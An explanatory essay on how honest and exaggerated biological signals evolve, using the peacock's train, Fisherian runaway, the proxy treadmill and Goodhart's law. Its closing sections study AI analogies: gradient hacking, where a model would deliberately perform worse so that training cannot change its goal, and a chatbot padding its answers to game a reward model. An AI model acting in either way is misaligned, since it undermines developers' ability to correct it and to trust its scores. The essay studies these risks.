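*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) offers an explanation of why some honest signals become extravagant and others don't. It starts with a trait whose best size for survival is already larger in better males. If that size is much larger in better males, a weak male has to grow the trait far beyond his own best size to pass as strong, so strong males hardly need to exaggerate. If the best size barely differs, a weak male can pass as strong with little extra growth, so strong males have to exaggerate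 to stand apart. In the model, halving the difference roughly doubles the exaggeration among the best males. The tail streamers of barn swallows broadly fit this account. The best length for flight varies with a male's quality and conveys almost all the information a female needs, yet real streamers are longer than that.

An ornament may also be only partly honest. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a signaling game and found that populations were far more likely to evolve partial honesty, even though full honesty was also possible.

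### Signals that are hard to fake

An *index signal* is hard to fake because it is closely tied to the quality it shows. Some spiders shake the web during a contest, and heavier spiders shake it more. Every spider does best to shake as hard as it can, so the shaking reveals its weight without any extra burden to deter faking.

Most supposed indices are less secure. A red deer stag with a longer neck has a deeper roar, and long-necked stags tend to be large and good at fighting. But a stag could grow a longer neck without becoming any stronger. Chisausky and colleagues think stags don't because the burden of such a neck would outweigh the benefit of the deception, which makes the roar another signal that is too burdensome to fake. Only a direct demonstration is unfakeable, such as a difficult dance when the female wants agility. If Singh and Jagadeeshan are right that a peacock adds whole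 rows of train feathers as he ages, the number of rows could be an index of age. Age is some evidence of an ability to survive, but it falls far short of showing that he has good genes.

### Do males with better trains have better chicks?

None of these models can establish that the peacock's train is honest. The direct test is to compare the offspring of different males. In *Improved growth and survival of offspring of peacocks with more elaborate trains* (1994), Petrie put eight peacocks in separate pens, each with four hens assigned at random so that the more attractive males wouldn't tend to get better mates. She reared the chicks under the same conditions, weighed them at 84 days and later released them in Whipsnade Park. Chicks whose fathers had larger eyespots were heavier at 84 days and more likely to be alive after two years.

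This is the best evidence that the train reveals something heritable, but it is weak. The chicks had only eight fathers, so one or two unusual males could have produced the pattern. Even with random pairing, a hen might put more resources into her eggs when she likes her mate, and the chicks' advantage could have come from that instead of from their father's genes.

Peahens do seem to adjust their eggs in this way. *Is the peacock's train an honest signal of genetic quality* (2009) describes another breeding experiment, which looked at the major histocompatibility complex, a group of immune genes whose diversity helps an animal resist disease. Males with more diverse genes tended to have longer trains, and hens laid more and larger eggs for them, but the hens did not appear to identify these males by their trains. Petrie and her colleagues also found that peacocks with elaborate trains had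 more fat and stronger immune defences. This suggests the train reflects a male's present condition, which he may or may not pass on.

Results from other species also give little support to the idea of good genes. Møller and Alatalo (1999), in *Good-genes effects in sexual selection*, combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.12 between a father's ornament and his offspring's survival. The correlation was real but explained only about 1.5% of the variation in survival. Prokop and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*, covered 90 studies of 55 species. Attractive males tended to have attractive sons, as Fisher's argument requires. Attractiveness had no overall association with the traits most closely tied to fitness, such as survival and fecundity, though it correlated with better condition and immune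 function.

### Should runaway be the default explanation?

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks biologists have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *The Lande–Kirkpatrick mechanism is the null model of evolution by intersexual selection* (2010), he complained that they accept an ornament as arbitrary only after ruling out every kind of quality it might reveal. Nobody can do that, because there is always another quality to test. Prum proposed that biologists should instead assume that an ornament reveals nothing beyond a male's availability for mating, unless they have good evidence that it does. Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models, in which no selection acts directly on the preference, would then serve as the null hypothesis.

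But choosing probably lowers a hen's fitness, and even a small loss erodes the preference in Lande's model. Treating runaway as the null hypothesis also favors it whenever a study is too small to reject it. With eight fathers, a study would usually miss a modest effect of good genes, and the ornament would be attributed to runaway. Still, Prum is right that being costly is not by itself a reason to expect an ornament to be honest.

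The two explanations may be compatible. Pomiankowski (1987), in *Sexual Selection*, found that a preference for costly ornaments that indicate good genes can run away if the ornament harms weak males more than strong ones, as in the top row of the table, or if it reveals strength directly. As in Fisher's process, the preference has to be fairly common before the runaway will start.

Kokko and colleagues (2002), in *The sexual selection continuum*, treated good genes and attractive sons as parts of a single benefit. A hen gains from a mate whose offspring leave many descendants, either because they live longer or because the sons mate more often. In their model, attractive males can survive better or worse than others, depending on how much they invest in display and how much choosing a mate lowers a hen's own breeding success. The preference can reinforce itself in either case, so finding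 that a showy peacock's chicks are sturdier would not rule out runaway.

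## Is the peacock's tail a case of Goodhart's law?

McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, compare mate choice to high-stakes testing in schools. When Texas attached high stakes to its tests, scores rose sharply, but pupils' reading did not improve. The stakes are high for peacocks too, because a male that attracts no hens leaves no chicks. Selection therefore favours males that look healthier than they are, and the least healthy males have the most to gain from looking healthier.

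### The proxy treadmill

McCoy and Haig argue that faking leads to a cycle, which they call the *proxy treadmill*. Suppose that healthier males of some bird species have redder feathers, so hens come to prefer red males. Some males then evolve feathers with a structure that makes the same pigment look 25% redder. They win more matings than their health warrants, and the new structure spreads. Hens can respond by demanding 25% more red, or by also judging something else, such as how vigorously a male dances. But a hen that stopped caring about red would have duller sons, whom other hens would reject, so the preference persists after redness stops indicating health. Males now have to be red and dance well, and the cycle repeats when some evolve a way to fake the dance.

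McCoy and Haig use Princeton University to show why one examiner can't easily drop a bad standard alone. Princeton began holding down students' grades in 2004, but no comparable university followed, and grades elsewhere kept rising. Critics said that low grades could hurt students applying for jobs, and some applicants chose other universities. Princeton gave up the policy in 2014.

There is good evidence that males fake signals. A male fiddler crab has one large claw, which he uses for fighting and display. McCoy and Haig report that 44% of males that lose this claw grow a large but fragile replacement. Male nursery web spiders court females with food wrapped in silk, but in one set of experiments they offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. They wrapped these gifts in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the female feeding long enough for the male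 to mate.

These cases don't show females raising their standards in response, which is the other half of the cycle. McCoy and Haig admit that this is hard to demonstrate in mate choice, because it requires reconstructing a signal's evolutionary history. They find clearer traces in pregnancy. A human embryo makes a hormone that imitates one of its mother's and keeps her from shedding the embryo. The mother's hormone has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, compared with 11 to 462 hours for the embryo's. Humans also have six copies of a gene for the embryo's hormone, while rhesus macaques have three. McCoy and Haig infer that embryos first used the hormone to cheat, that mothers came to require more of it, and that embryos then evolved ways to produce more. The treadmill can therefore run without Fisher's process, since a mother doesn't need other mothers to share her standard.

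### A general scheme

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to brains, firms and governments. Its opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials offered one cent for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands, but soon people saw rats without tails running around the city, and some residents bred rats for the money. The table shows what fills each of the scheme's four roles for Hanoi and for peafowl.

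| Role | Hanoi | Peafowl |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, which rewards or selects others | French officials | Peahens |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Fit offspring |
| Agents, which the regulator rewards or selects | Residents | Peacocks |
| Proxy | Rats' tails | The train |

John and colleagues claim only that peahens behave as if they were pursuing the goal, whether or not they have it in mind. Selection can then lead peacocks to exaggerate the proxy, much as a bounty on rat tails led residents of Hanoi to supply tails without getting rid of the rats. They use "proxy failure" to mean that the proxy tracks the goal less closely, but it need not become useless.

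John and colleagues propose two conditions that together create pressure towards failure. First, the regulator's response to the proxy must have consequences for the agents, as a peahen's choice of mate does for peacocks. Second, there must be ways to raise the proxy that don't advance the goal equally, such as a gene that brightens feathers without improving health. They expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, which offer more of these shortcuts, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

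Several things can limit the pressure to exaggerate a signal. An index signal is hard to raise without the quality it shows, and a costly signal may not be worth faking. Selection also acts on the hens, because those that choose males with false signals have worse chicks. And a peacock with too large a train dies, much as a firm goes bankrupt if its managers reward the wrong things for too long. A poor proxy can still survive if these limits are weak, or if getting better information would take hens more effort than it is worth.

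### Is runaway a kind of treadmill?

John and colleagues describe Fisherian runaway as one possible instance of the proxy treadmill. Both processes can exaggerate an ornament, and in both, a hen does worse if she alone abandons the shared preference. Runaway depends on a genetic correlation between ornament and preference, but they say the treadmill needs only a conflict of interest between choosy females and low-quality males.

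But Lande's model has no such conflict. Its males don't differ in any hidden quality, and a hen raises the same number of chicks whichever male she picks, so a male with a large ornament isn't deceiving her. Since runaway can happen without the conflict that the treadmill requires, it seems better to treat them as separate processes that can occur together. Fisher's account combines them more naturally, because the ornament first indicates vigour and then keeps growing past the best length for survival.

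We can't tell which process produced an ornament just from how elaborate it is, since runaway can also produce elaborate ornaments in models. Evidence that males had found ways to make an old signal with fewer resources, and that females had then started judging them on an additional signal, would support the treadmill explanation.

### When should a costly signal stay honest?

In Grafen's model, ornaments that handicap males can remain reliable signals of quality at equilibrium, while McCoy and Haig think males will eventually make them unreliable. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, traces this kind of disagreement to an assumption about the handicap. Models like Grafen's fix how much each extra unit of ornament handicaps a male of a given quality. But selection for larger ornaments also favours males that can grow them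 with less of a handicap.

In the invented example earlier, a train tripled a male's matings but cut a weak male's chance of survival from 60% to 15%, so a weak male lost by growing one. If feathers that took fewer resources to grow raised the 15% to 25%, he would gain instead, since 0.25 × 3 is 0.75, compared with 0.6 without a train. Every male would then grow a train, and hens could no longer use it to pick out the strong ones. Such savings seem to occur. John and colleagues describe fish that colour themselves with alternative pigments, which may take fewer resources, and birds whose feather structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment.

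Harris compares how fast males increase their investment in a signal, how fast the signal's cost falls, and how fast females change their preferences. A costly signal should resist the treadmill if its cost falls much more slowly than males increase their investment, and if females quickly stop relying on inflated signals. If the cost falls faster than investment grows, even a costly signal will eventually inflate, unless investment grows very slowly. If females change their preferences slowly, the treadmill also slows, but only because they keep responding to inflated signals.

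This scheme sorts existing models rather than adding a new one. Harris notes that nobody had modelled what happens as the burden of signalling falls, and that females' mistakes in reading a signal might start the treadmill even when that burden is fixed. The scheme is also hard to apply to the peacock, because nobody has measured whether a train burdens a weak male more than a strong one, let alone whether that difference has shrunk.

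### Whose goal fails?

In a commentary published with John and colleagues' paper, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that runaway is a proxy failure. In his view, a peahen's true goal is to have more grandchicks than other hens, and sturdy sons don't help her if no hen will mate with them.

In the earlier example of fashion among hens, the ornamented male's sons were less likely to survive but gave their mother more grandchicks. The ornament therefore worked as a guide to fitness even though it failed as a guide to viability.

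But on Lande's line of equilibria, a hen gains nothing by being choosy, and she is worse off if choosing uses up time or energy. Nonacs also suggests that genes for the ornament and the preference became linked because the preference benefited hens. In Lande's model, they become linked whether or not hens benefit, because choosy hens mate with ornamented males.

John and colleagues accept that the train can be a good guide to grandchicks, but reply that no goal is the correct one and that any claim of failure depends on which goal one has in mind. They imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where a predator catches males with above-average tails. This population would waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness. The argument would be stronger for a species in which fathers help to raise the young. Peahens raise chicks alone, so many males can die without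 reducing the number of chicks, as long as enough remain to mate with every hen.

That leaves viability as the goal most likely to have failed, but there is little evidence that it did in peacocks. Nobody has shown that the train became a worse guide to vigour as peahens came to choose mates by it, and Petrie's small breeding experiment suggests that the train still indicates vigour to some extent.

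### What if the judge changes too?

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors. If differences in trains were due equally to vigour and luck, a male whose train was 2 units above average would typically be only 1 unit above average in vigour.
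- **Extremal.** The proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at extremes. A slightly longer tail might indicate vigour when a very long one doesn't.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial.** Agents with different goals exploit the measure, as the spiders do with their worthless gifts.

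Any of these could make the train a worse guide to vigour, but none describes runaway, because Manheim and Garrabrant treat the regulator's goal as fixed. They mention evolution in a footnote, as a case where each generation comes from the individuals selected in the last. That accounts for changes in the males, but in runaway the hens' preference changes as well.

The closest match to Fisherian runaway is a type of adversarial case called the cobra effect, after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty. In the cobra effect, the regulator's reward changes what the agents pursue. In runaway, the males also change what the hens reward, because successful males inherit their mothers' preference for the trait that made them successful and pass it on to the next generation of hens.

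### Runaway and gradient hacking

AI researchers have compared the peacock's tail to a way AI training might go wrong. Developers usually train a neural network by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, in small steps that improve its score. The post *Gradient hacking* uses that name for a hypothetical case in which a model has acquired its own goal and deliberately steers its training to protect it. For instance, the model might perform worse whenever training altered the goal, so that gradient descent would undo the change.

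Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, argues that it is not, because no agent directs the runaway, but finds several similarities. Survival gives slow and patchy feedback about which males are fit, while a tail is easy to see, so selection for tails can take over from selection for survival. Males with smaller tails would be more agile and use less energy, but peahens' preferences stop the population from evolving that way. A showy peacock would also do badly if it moved somewhere with more predators or less food, just as an AI model that has learned the wrong goal may fail outside its training environment.

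Whether the second likeness holds depends on which goal one has in mind. Kidd's claim that runaway reduces the peacock's fitness is true only if fitness means survival.

Kidd also lists differences between runaway and gradient descent. Runaway can boost fairly arbitrary traits, and it takes place in a population, which gradient descent doesn't have. Natural selection is probably also noisier than gradient descent and more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

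The post's main lesson is that the pressure from training should be stronger than any pressure a goal inside the model can exert. One could get agile peacocks by making predators and hunger so dangerous that large tails were never a net advantage. Lande's model supports this. In the worked example with *B* = 2, the ornament ran away because *B*/*G* was above the threshold of 1.4. If survival depended more heavily on the ornament, so that *w* was 5 instead of 25, the threshold would be 3 and the ornament would settle at a size of 1. This is harder to arrange for AI because, while predators act directly on survival, developers usually train a model on a score that is itself a proxy, and training harder on a faulty score can make the model's behavior worse.

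Kidd also concludes that researchers shouldn't assume a prominent trait in an AI system is there because it is useful, and that something much like gradient hacking might arise without an agent behind it. Kidd suggests adapting ecological models of runaway to study the problem in very small AI models. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) describes failed attempts to construct toy gradient hackers by hand, but acknowledges that a lack of creativity may have been the cause. A Fisherian process might be easier to build, since no part of it has to plan.

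### Fixed and changing evaluators

Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's judgements to score answers. A reward model that stays fixed during the chatbot's training resembles hens whose preference can't evolve. Suppose people preferred longer answers because these tended to be more thorough, and the reward model learned to give longer answers higher scores. The chatbot could then raise its score by padding its answers. This is an extremal case of Goodhart's law and could do a lot of harm, but the padding would not make the reward model favour length more strongly. The ornament in Lande's model also stopped growing when the hens' preference couldn't respond.

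Now suppose the chatbot grades its own answers, and training it to write longer answers also makes it prefer longer ones. Each round of training would then shift the standard for the next. The parameters shared by the writer and the grader would correspond to the genetic correlation. If the average answer grew by 100 words in a round and the preferred length by only 50, the answers would eventually catch up. If the preferred length grew by 150, they would fall further behind every round. Lande's threshold for this ratio of preference growth to trait growth is 1 when nothing else limits the ornament. An outside check, such as people who mark down padded answers, would raise the threshold.

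This comparison is an inference from Lande's equations, and Kidd does not make it. The equations describe inheritance, not gradient descent, so their numerical results may not apply to chatbot training. The correlation arises automatically in peafowl from who mates with whom, but in a chatbot it would have to come from the training, which could just as easily leave the grader's taste unchanged.

The distinction matters for one common remedy, which is to use several proxies and revise them continually. Some commentators on John and colleagues' paper recommend this. John and colleagues agree that it can slow proxy failure, but argue that a combined score can still fail. Revising a reward model should help if people read the chatbot's new answers and judge whether they are useful. It could make things worse if the new standard comes from answers that the old standard rewarded.
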